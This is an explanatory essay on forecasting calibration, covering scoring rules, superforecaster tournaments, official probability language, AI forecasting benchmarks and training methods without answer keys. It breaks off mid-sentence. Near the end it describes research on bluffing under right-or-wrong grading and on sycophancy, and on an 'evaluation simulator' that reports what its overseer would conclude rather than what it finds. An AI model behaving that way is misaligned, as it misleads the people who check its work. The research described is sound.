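
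### A score that rewards candour

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q. She expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p:

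p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She can do nothing about p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain she is. The other term, (q − p)², is the price of misreporting, and it disappears only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score. These are the costs for a forecaster who believes that the chance is 70 percent:

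| She reports | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Overstating or understating a probability by 20 points adds the same 0.04 to a forecaster's average penalty. An assistant whose estimate is 70 percent therefore does as badly by saying "it could go either way", which implies about 50 percent, as by saying 90 percent.

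Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper, because a forecaster can lower her expected loss by misreporting her belief. If the loss were the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believes 70 percent would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70 percent and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. The logarithmic rule, which sets the loss at the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper but penalises overclaiming more than over-hedging. Under that rule, reporting 90 percent raises her expected loss by about 0.15 compared with reporting 70 percent, and reporting 50 percent raises it by about 0.08. A developer who thinks overclaiming is worse than over-hedging could use it and still reward candour.

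All this assumes that the forecaster wants a good average score. Someone who has to finish first among hundreds of rivals may do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky.

### Calibration and discrimination

The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American business cycles, counts 12 recessions that began between 1946 and 2025. An economist who announced a 15 percent chance of a new recession every January would have been perfectly calibrated, since recessions began in 15 percent of those 80 years. But her forecasts would have been nearly useless for judging whether a recession was more likely this year than last.

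A second economist says 50 percent in 20 of the years, and recessions begin in 10 of them. In the other 60 years he says about 3 percent, and two recessions begin. He is just as well calibrated, but he can also tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability called discrimination. His average Brier score is 0.087 and hers is 0.128.

The Brier score can measure both abilities because it splits into three parts. The score equals the penalty for miscalibration, plus the loss from always quoting the base rate (the frequency of the event in similar past cases), minus the credit for discrimination. Neither economist has a calibration penalty, and their scores differ only by his discrimination credit of 0.041.

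### What Tetlock's tournaments found

Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran four annual forecasting tournaments for five university teams. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as level playing fields that show who gives the most accurate probabilities on which topics.

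The team also ran experiments inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the first two years on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The team randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training. The best version of the training taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams.

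The tournament added up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. On that scale 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. These are the average scores from the second year, according to when people made their forecasts:

| Forecasters | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
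| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone started out only slightly more accurate than if they had always answered 50 percent. Superforecasters were more accurate in a question's first week than these people were in its last, when much more news was available. Their lead reflects both skill and teamwork, because the researchers chose them for their records and then let them work together. But their scores didn't slip back in the second year, as they should have if luck had produced those records.

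Training had a smaller effect. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent across all four years. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, found that the 743 volunteers they analysed were above average in intelligence and political knowledge.

### The working rules

Tournament organisers first write a question precise enough for some event or ruling to resolve it. "Will Berlusconi fall?" is too vague, so the actual question listed resignation, a lost election, a lost confidence vote and any other departure, and it gave a date. Such questions are hard to write. The organisers of a spring 2026 tournament for AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had to annul 30 of their 327 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*.

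The forecaster then gives a number or a range with defined limits. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes what can happen otherwise. In 1961 President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had roughly a 30 percent chance of success, but wrote in their report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author later explained that the phrase was supposed to mean "not too good". Kennedy apparently took it as encouragement, and the invasion failed.

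Forecasters start with the base rate and then consider what is special about the case. The right base rate depends on the exact question. A recession began in 15 percent of the years from 1946 to 2025, but one was under way at some point in more than a quarter of them, because many recessions lasted into a second year. Metaculus gives its own AI forecasters similar instructions. Before giving a probability, they must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. They must also put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly.

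Forecasters revise their numbers openly when the evidence changes. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that how often people updated their forecasts predicted their accuracy better than any other behaviour measured. Updating openly also matters for honesty, because a forecaster who quietly raises the chance of a recession from 20 to 60 percent as the economy weakens can later claim to have expected one all along.

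The last rule is to keep a record, because only a long series of forecasts can show calibration. Chat assistants usually break this rule, and once the chat ends, nobody compares the forecast with what happened. A developer could log dated forecasts and score them, and a user can at least save the reply.

### Can a one-off event have a probability?

Forecasters can count past recessions, but many political questions have no such record, and some people doubt that a probability means anything for an event that can happen only once, such as a particular war. In his 2019 book *War and Chance*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman responds that leaders can't avoid judging such probabilities, because approving a risky operation makes sense only if its chance of success is high enough to justify the likely losses. If analysts leave that chance vague, leaders still judge it, but nobody can examine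 their judgement.

The 2019 chapter, which Friedman co-wrote, notes that whether an event counts as unique depends on what one compares it with. A government may face a crisis that is new in its details, but many other governments have faced crises. The tournaments consisted largely of questions about such events, and good forecasters consistently beat poor ones on them, which would be hard to explain if their probabilities were meaningless.

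Critics also object that the numbers are falsely precise. An analyst who says 63 percent seems to claim that she can tell it from 62, and a reader may mistake a hunch for a measurement. Part of this objection can be tested, because if the finer distinctions in a forecast carried no information, rounding them off would do no harm on average. When the Good Judgment researchers rounded superforecasters' numbers to the nearest 10 percent, the forecasters' scores became significantly worse. Friedman and others later ran a similar test on more than 750,000 forecasts and found that rounding them into the seven bands that US intelligence analysts use also made them less accurate.

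These results justify fine distinctions by people with a record of making them well, on questions that stayed open for about three months on average, but not "37 percent" from a system with no track record answering a question about 2050. In that case, a range such as "between 20 and 50 percent" is more honest, as long as the speaker would be surprised to learn that a well-informed forecaster put the chance outside it.

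### Official words for probability

Institutions that advise governments have often used words instead of numbers, and then had to decide what the words meant. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said he had been thinking of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, as he recounted in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

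Kent and a colleague made a table that assigned numbers to a few phrases. They first tried 11 levels, but decided that neither the evidence nor the reader could support such fine distinctions, and settled for five between impossibility and certainty. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a bogus precision and liked the flavour of phrases such as "may well". Kent replied that such phrases suggest odds without committing the writer to any. He advised estimators to "let the judgment be unmistakable and let it be unmistakably ours", and disliked "it appears" and "it seems", which leave unclear who is making the judgement.

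Numbers themselves have never caught on. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines in 1976, according to the CIA, but in 2019 quantitative estimates were still the exception. Banded words did become official policy. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, is the rulebook that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The three scales compare like this, with slightly different wording in each:

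| Phrase | Kent | ODNI | Mastrandrea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| About even | 40–60% | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60 percent chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". If an assistant uses either term without a number, the user has to guess which scale applies, and how readers understand such terms in practice is a separate issue.

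Directive 203 also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. When they return to a topic, they must say whether their judgement has changed and, if so, what new information or reasoning changed it. These rules would improve an assistant that avoids hard questions by saying "nobody can know" or reverses its position without comment.

### Confidence based on evidence and agreement

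The IPCC has a second scale for cases where giving a probability would overstate what is known. Authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on how much good evidence there is and how far the evidence and the experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading these levels as probabilities. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should describe the evidence and the disagreement without giving a confidence level. They must also not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

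That last rule deals with an ambiguity. "Fifty percent" can describe a coin toss, which everyone understands, or a question the speaker has barely studied. New evidence would hardly change the first estimate but could easily change the second.

This makes the scale well suited to contested questions such as whether the last minimum wage rise cost jobs. No one could ever test a probability for that effect, but anyone can look up how many studies there are, how good they are and whether they agree. An assistant might say, "There is a lot of research on this, and economists still disagree about what it shows. I lean towards little effect on jobs, with low confidence." The user can check the first sentence, which explains the low confidence in the second.

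Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that agreement can mislead, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. An assistant shouldn't treat agreement among several AI models as agreement among experts, because the models' answers aren't independent. It is also hard to hold a speaker accountable for a confidence level, because a phrase like "medium confidence" can't be given a Brier score.

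Directive 203 also separates confidence from likelihood, and doesn't allow both in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" can easily confuse the strength of the evidence with the likelihood of the attack. The need for such rules had become clear after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University.

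### How well AI systems forecast now

The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on short-term questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better:

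| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave a 41 percent probability to events that happened and the professionals gave those events 50 percent. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 49.9 percent against 50, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters in the summer were still human.

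Other contests have had similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reported in August that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported in October that AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but had written a year earlier that these systems couldn't compete with the best humans.

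ForecastBench, a separate test, has caused more argument. In July its organisers announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It objects that when an AI system is anchored to market prices, its forecasts move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. *The copier line* supports part of this objection, reporting that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they had been shown and none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but an assistant that does so should say where its number came from.

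The success of ten selected bots also doesn't carry over to every chatbot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1 against the professionals. In the spring, Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots, which used the same simple prompt with different models, and the best finished 18th out of 173. Versions that spent longer reasoning beat the standard versions of the same models in all eight comparisons. A quick reply in a chat window may therefore fall well short of what the model can do.

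### "Will there be a recession next year?"

An assistant that gets this question in December 2026 could ask which country and which definition the user has in mind, but it is usually more helpful to choose the likeliest reading and say so. In the following reply the history is real, while the current economic conditions and the adjustments for them are invented:

> A recession probably won't start in 2027, assuming you mean in the United States. I'd put the chance at about 12 percent. Twelve recessions began there in the 80 years up to 2025, so my starting point is 15 percent. I've gone slightly lower because output is growing and employers are still hiring, but not much lower because a shock that nobody sees in the data can start a recession, as one did in 2020. If unemployment rose by half a percentage point over the next few months, I'd go up to about 40 percent. I'm counting a recession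 only if the National Bureau of Economic Research dates its start to 2027. The bureau can take a year to decide, so the end of 2028 would be a good time to check this forecast.

The definition of a recession can change whether a forecast counts as correct. In 2022 official figures initially showed two consecutive quarters of shrinking output, but the bureau never declared a recession. A forecaster who hadn't stated which definition she was using could have claimed success that year whether or not she had predicted a recession.

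The assistant also takes a small risk by moving from 15 percent to 12. Its Brier score improves from 0.023 to 0.014 if no recession starts, but worsens from 0.72 to 0.77 if one does. The move improves the expected score only if the real chance is below 13.5 percent, so the assistant should make it only if it has reason to think that its reading of the hiring figures adds information beyond the historical average.

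Most users won't want four paragraphs, but a one-sentence reply can still follow the main rules: "Probably not; I'd put the chance that an officially dated US recession starts in 2027 at about 12 percent, slightly below the historical average."

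## Can calibration be tested or trained when no answer ever arrives?

An assistant that puts the chance of a 2027 recession at 12 percent can have that forecast scored by the end of 2028. If it says there is a 30 percent chance that the last minimum wage rise reduced employment, that estimate will never be scored. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect bad probabilities without an outcome to check them against. They compare a speaker's answers with each other, with a second forecaster's answers, or with what other people expected. These comparisons can prove that something is wrong but not that a probability is right.

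### Probabilities that contradict each other

Suppose one user asks an assistant for the chance that the wage rise reduced employment, and it says 30 percent. Another user asks for the chance that it didn't, and the assistant says 50 percent. The two probabilities should add up to 100 percent, so we can tell that at least one is wrong without measuring the effect of the wage rise.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. A tester picks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and checks whether the model's answers are related in the same way. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such rules for probabilities. Four of them look like this when applied to the recession forecast:

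| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 100 percent | If a recession has a 12 percent chance, no recession has an 88 percent chance |
| Rewording changes nothing | "Will a recession start in 2027?" and "Will 2027 see the start of a recession?" get the same number |
| A broader event is at least as likely | A recession in 2027 or 2028 has at least a 12 percent chance |
| The chance of both events is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first | If unemployment has a 50 percent chance of passing 6 percent in a recession, the chance of both is 6 percent |

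Models of the time often broke these rules. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 missed the first rule by more than 20 points on 11 percent of question pairs. It seriously violated Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, in 59 percent of cases. Randomness explained only a small part of the problem. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times, they found fewer than a fifth as many serious disagreements as when they reworded it.

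Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to a recession and 60 percent to no recession. She should be willing to pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one that pays a dollar if there is a recession and one that pays a dollar if there isn't. She spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar either way. The researchers' actual measure uses a logarithmic betting scheme, which gives more weight to errors near certainty. The forecaster loses 0.01 units if she gives 50 and 60 percent to an event and its opposite, and nearly 0.06 if she gives them 89 and 1 percent, even though both pairs miss 100 percent by ten points.

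OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, lost at least 0.01 units on 58 percent of the opposite pairs that the team built from questions on forecasting sites. Today's models may well do better. For uncheckable questions, it matters more whether consistency predicts accuracy, and the evidence on that is mixed. Across the forecasters tested, violations of the last rule in the table correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the first rule, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Paleka and colleagues add that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which by itself would produce some correlation.

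If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, removing it should make forecasts more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy when they built a forecaster that generates related questions, finds contradictions among its answers and adjusts the numbers until they agree. It became more consistent on the rules they had corrected for, but not reliably on the others. Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious inconsistencies between a question and its opposite fell from 11 to 3 percent, while those between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17 percent.

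A forecaster can also easily pass some of the tests without knowing anything. If it answers 50 percent to every question, it satisfies the first two rules but fails the last one, because half of 50 percent is 25 percent, not 50. A tester should therefore use many rules together. But even a forecaster that passed all of them could be badly wrong. An assistant that gives a 90 percent chance of a recession and a 10 percent chance of no recession is just as consistent as one that gives 12 and 88 percent.

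### Changes of mind that anyone could predict

An assistant's estimates must also be consistent with how it plans to revise them. If it would become more worried after bad news, it must become less worried after good news. In the sample reply about the 2027 recession, the assistant gave a 12 percent chance and promised to raise it to about 40 percent if unemployment rose by half a point. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance of unemployment rising that much, it must also plan to lower its estimate to about 9 percent if the rise doesn't happen, because 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 8.9 is roughly 12.

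More generally, your belief today should equal the average of the beliefs you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is. This is called the martingale property. For example, if you expect to be more confident in a claim after thinking about it for an hour, you already have a reason to be more confident in it now.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test whether language models really weigh the evidence when they reason or mainly talk themselves into what they already thought. Another model, GPT-4o, read each piece of reasoning and rated how strongly the text supported a claim at different points. The researchers then fitted a line through many such cases:

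change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M, the Martingale Score, should be close to zero because a model's starting belief shouldn't predict how that belief changes. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 80 percent will on average move 6 points further upwards than one that starts at 20 percent. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

The experiment covered six models, three prompts and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on questions from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. These are shifts per step of reasoning, so they can add up. Telling a model to think critically hardly changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no special prompt.

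The forecasting questions had outcomes, so He and colleagues could compare entrenchment with accuracy. More entrenched setups tended to have worse Brier scores, and those with an entrenchment score of around 0.04 did worse than they would have by always answering 50 percent. If the same holds for opinions, models reason worst on the questions where users are least able to notice. But no one can confirm this with ChangeMyView questions. The researchers also did not establish a link between entrenchment and accuracy on a third kind of question, whether a conference would accept a research paper.

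The score has two further weaknesses. A model whose belief never changes gets a perfect zero, however strong the evidence against that belief. GPT-4o also could judge only what the models wrote, so if a model starts with cautious phrases and states its view more fully later, its text will seem to show growing conviction even though its belief hasn't changed.

### Two forecasters who cannot both be calibrated

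Comparing two forecasters can reveal errors that one forecaster's answers don't. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two forecasters estimate the chance that each of several investments will double in value. One says 10 percent for half of the investments and 70 percent for the other half. The other says 50 percent every time.

If the first forecaster is calibrated, 10 percent of one half of the investments and 70 percent of the other will double, or 40 percent overall. If the second is calibrated, 50 percent will double. These rates can't both be right, so we know before any investment has succeeded or failed that at least one forecaster is miscalibrated. Kong and colleagues call two forecasters mutually calibrated if both would be calibrated under some possible pattern of outcomes, which isn't the case here.

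To work out who is wrong, we need more information. Suppose we already know that the forecaster who always says 50 percent is calibrated. Then the other's numbers are too low by 10 points on average, and the smallest correction is to raise both, to 20 and 80 percent. This improves her average Brier score by exactly 0.01, whichever investments double, as long as half of them do. The following figures are for 200 investments, 100 in each half:

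| Number that double in the "10 percent" half | Number that double in the "70 percent" half | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

In the second case, she can't tell good investments from bad ones at all, but the correction still helps. Kong and colleagues prove that such an improvement can be guaranteed if and only if the two forecasters are not mutually calibrated.

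Their experiments rely on a peculiarity of how companies build language models. A base model, trained only to predict text, is often less accurate but better calibrated than the version that developers then train to follow instructions. The team used three base models as references to correct the corresponding instruction-tuned models. The correct answers played no part in fitting the correction, though the team used them afterwards to test it. These are the average gaps between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

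| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 points | 12.7 points | 3.5 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.1 points | 25.3 points | 13.4 points |
| Ministral-3-8B | 5.3 points | 16.6 points | 2.2 points |

The instruction-tuned models kept their higher accuracy. On a second test, of common sense, the correction cut the gap by half or more for all three. The reference didn't have to be very good. One base model was off by 13.5 points on that test, and using it still reduced its instruction-tuned counterpart's gap from 16.9 to 5.7 points.

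To use this method, we need a reason to trust the reference, and we normally get that from questions with known answers. We know that the base models are fairly well calibrated on general knowledge because people have checked their answers, but nobody has been able to do that for the effects of minimum wages. Using one to correct an assistant's 30 percent would therefore mean assuming that the base model is also well calibrated on contested economics. If the reference is far off, the correction can make the assistant's estimate worse.

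Forecasters can also agree too easily. If the first forecaster had said 20 and 80 percent, her average would have been 50 percent and the comparison would have revealed no error, even if she had confused the good half with the bad half.

The idea also requires an outcome that exists, even if nobody observes it. The effect of the wage rise meets this condition, but the quality of a poem may not. One could replace "Is this poem good?" with "Would most poetry editors accept it?", but that changes what the user asked. Kong and colleagues also warn that their calculation may be infeasible for open-ended answers, because it grows with the number of things a model might say.

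### How the Bayesian truth serum rewards sincere opinions

Another approach gives people a reason to say what they think even when nobody can check it. Drazen Prelec introduced the best-known method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The answer then earns a score:

answer score = ln(share of people who gave this answer ÷ average share that people predicted for it)

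The average is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the n predictions together and taking the nth root. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. It multiplies each possible answer's actual share by ln(predicted share ÷ actual share) and adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and all others score below zero.

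To see why this encourages honesty, suppose a large group of readers judge whether a poem is good. They all know that half of such poems are crowd-pleasers, which 70 percent of readers like, and half are acquired tastes, which 30 percent like, but they don't know which kind this one is. A reader who likes it should think there is a 70 percent chance that it is a crowd-pleaser, because her own reaction is evidence. She therefore predicts that 58 percent of readers will like it (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30). A reader who dislikes it predicts 42 percent.

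If the poem is a crowd-pleaser, 70 percent call it good, while the average prediction was only about 53 percent. The answer "good" then scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.53), or 0.28. Here are all the scores, assuming that everyone else is honest:

| Answer | If it is a crowd-pleaser | If it is an acquired taste | What a reader who likes it expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | +0.28 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
| "Not good" | −0.43 | +0.28 | −0.22 |

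A reader who likes the poem therefore expects to do better by saying so, even if she suspects that most critics will disagree. The calculation depends only on how one reader's opinion relates to other readers' opinions, not on whether the poem is good, so it would work equally well if poetry were purely a matter of taste.

For the same reason, the method doesn't reward truth. If most people sincerely believe a myth, the method can reward people for repeating it. It doesn't directly elicit degrees of confidence either. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the truth serum works only for questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a journal should publish a paper. Someone who is 70 percent confident that eating meat is wrong can report "wrong", but can't report the 70 percent unless the answers are bands of confidence.

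According to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016), the guarantee of honesty also requires a large group whose members start with the same background beliefs. Those beliefs must treat the members as interchangeable, and the members' opinions must be independent of each other once the overall spread of opinion is fixed. In the example, once we know the poem is an acquired taste, learning that one reader dislikes it doesn't help us predict whether the next reader will.

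Collusion breaks this last assumption. Suppose the poem is an acquired taste, and 100 honest readers judge it. The poet recruits 100 friends who all answer "good" and predict that 42 percent of people will say so. Now 65 percent call the poem good, against an average prediction of 44 percent. The answer "good" scores +0.39 when it should have scored −0.43. The friends lose about 0.11 for their poor predictions but still gain overall, while honest readers who disliked the poem score lower than before.

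AI models can cause the same problem without colluding, because their answers aren't independent. Polling 50 assistants about the minimum wage and rewarding answers that are more common than the assistants predicted would reward any error they share, unless their predictions fully accounted for how similar their answers would be.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

In a simpler method, reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict other forecasters' forecasts (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, *Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). For example, two panels of skilled forecasters might each estimate the chance that the last wage rise reduced employment. The organisers can score each panel by how close it comes to the other's median, without anyone knowing the true effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each panel expects the other to aim for accuracy, the natural answer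 to converge on is the most accurate one.

Karger and colleagues first tested this on questions that had answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group, which is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate careful work. The method can also handle questions about what would have happened under different conditions, which is the missing part of the minimum wage question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends it for long-range scenarios too.

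The result may not carry over when a whole profession shares a blind spot, because the method then rewards predicting the blind spot. It can also penalize someone for knowing more than others. For example, a forecaster who has found a coding error in an influential wage study might think there is a 50 percent chance that the rise reduced employment, but expect the other panel, which hasn't seen the error, to say 20 percent. She would then expect to score best by reporting 20 percent. Under the truth serum, she could at least report her own view separately from her prediction of everyone else's.

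A model trained only by reciprocal scoring could likewise become very good at predicting what experts would say, but its numbers wouldn't measure its own confidence.

### Why ordinary grading teaches models to guess

Many common rewards used to train models favour bluffing. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models invent answers partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20 percent chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so the model maximises its score by always guessing.

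One proposal is to tell the model how many points it will lose for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and no answer scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when p − 3(1 − p) > 0, where p is the chance of being right. That requires p to exceed 75 percent. This discourages weak guesses, but the model still doesn't have to say how confident it is in the answers it gives.

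Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to deal with this. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward is 1 or 0 for being right or wrong, minus the squared gap between c and that 1 or 0. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)²

The model does best by stating its real confidence, which earns p². Because p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. These are the expected rewards for a strong and a weak answer:

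| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | With Brier term, honest confidence | With Brier term, claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.60 |

Damani and colleagues found that this reward made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The method requires someone to know whether each answer was right, so a trainer can use it on trivia and resolved forecasts but not directly on the effects of the wage rise.

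### Training a model against its own other answers

Several teams have tried to train models without an answer key by rewarding agreement. A trainer can sample many of a model's replies to the same question and treat the most common one as correct. This sometimes improves reasoning, but it also rewards mistakes that the model makes consistently.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum as the reward in training a small open model to be less sycophantic. The training questions were true-or-false, and in each one the user first stated an opinion. For each question, the model produced 64 separate replies, each with an answer and an estimate of how many people would say "true". The trainer then scored the replies against each other, as if they came from 64 people.

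Before training, the model changed its answer on 23 percent of test questions when the user stated an opinion. Afterwards it did so on 4 percent, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The reward didn't use the correct answers. It still worked about as well as two earlier methods that did, and better than a third, but it needed much more computing power.

The theory behind the method only concerns whether the model reports its own belief, so the training wouldn't correct a false belief that the model holds firmly. A group that inverted every answer would earn the same reward as one that told the truth, but Mytsyk and colleagues expect training to settle on the truth because the model starts out mostly truthful. In two of their runs, all 64 replies became identical, so every reply scored zero and the model stopped learning. They trained each version only once and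 don't prove that the training must reduce sycophancy.

In 2026, Qiu and colleagues trained models without answer keys by using peer prediction, a family of methods that includes the Bayesian truth serum. A model is rewarded when its answer helps predict another model's answer. Using two models may expose errors that one model repeats in all its replies, but it helps less if both learned the same error.

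All the main results of Mytsyk and colleagues come from questions with known answers, because they needed those answers to check whether the training had worked. In principle, one could use the same reward on "Is eating meat wrong?", where it might stop a model from telling vegetarians one thing and farmers another. That would make the model more honest, but it wouldn't show whether its consistent answer was a good one.

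### Does honesty carry over from checkable questions?

Since the best-understood rewards need an answer key, developers may have to train on checkable questions and hope that calibration carries over to the rest. Some evidence is encouraging. Damani and colleagues found better calibration on kinds of question they hadn't used in training. Another team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions with known outcomes, and its calibration also improved on unrelated tests. Its long-term predictions, whose outcomes weren't yet known, became more consistent with each other too.

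The second result is the most relevant because it includes questions without available answers. But consistency is only weak evidence of calibration, and long-term forecasts are still about facts. The experiments don't show whether a model that learned to say "70 percent" honestly about elections would also report its moral doubts honestly. The work on belief entrenchment gives some reason not to assume it would, since the same models drifted further towards their starting views on ChangeMyView questions than on forecasts.

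There is also a theoretical obstacle to training a system to report honestly on things that its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and call such things latent. In one of their examples, a model learns to say whether computer code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. The engineer marks every training example correctly but would miss some subtle bugs in harder code.

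The model could learn either of two policies:

- Say whether the code is correct, as far as the model can tell.
- Say what the engineer would conclude.

Both earn full marks in training. They differ only on code with bugs that the model can find and the engineer can't, where the second policy is dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call a system that follows it an evaluation simulator. They prove two results about it:

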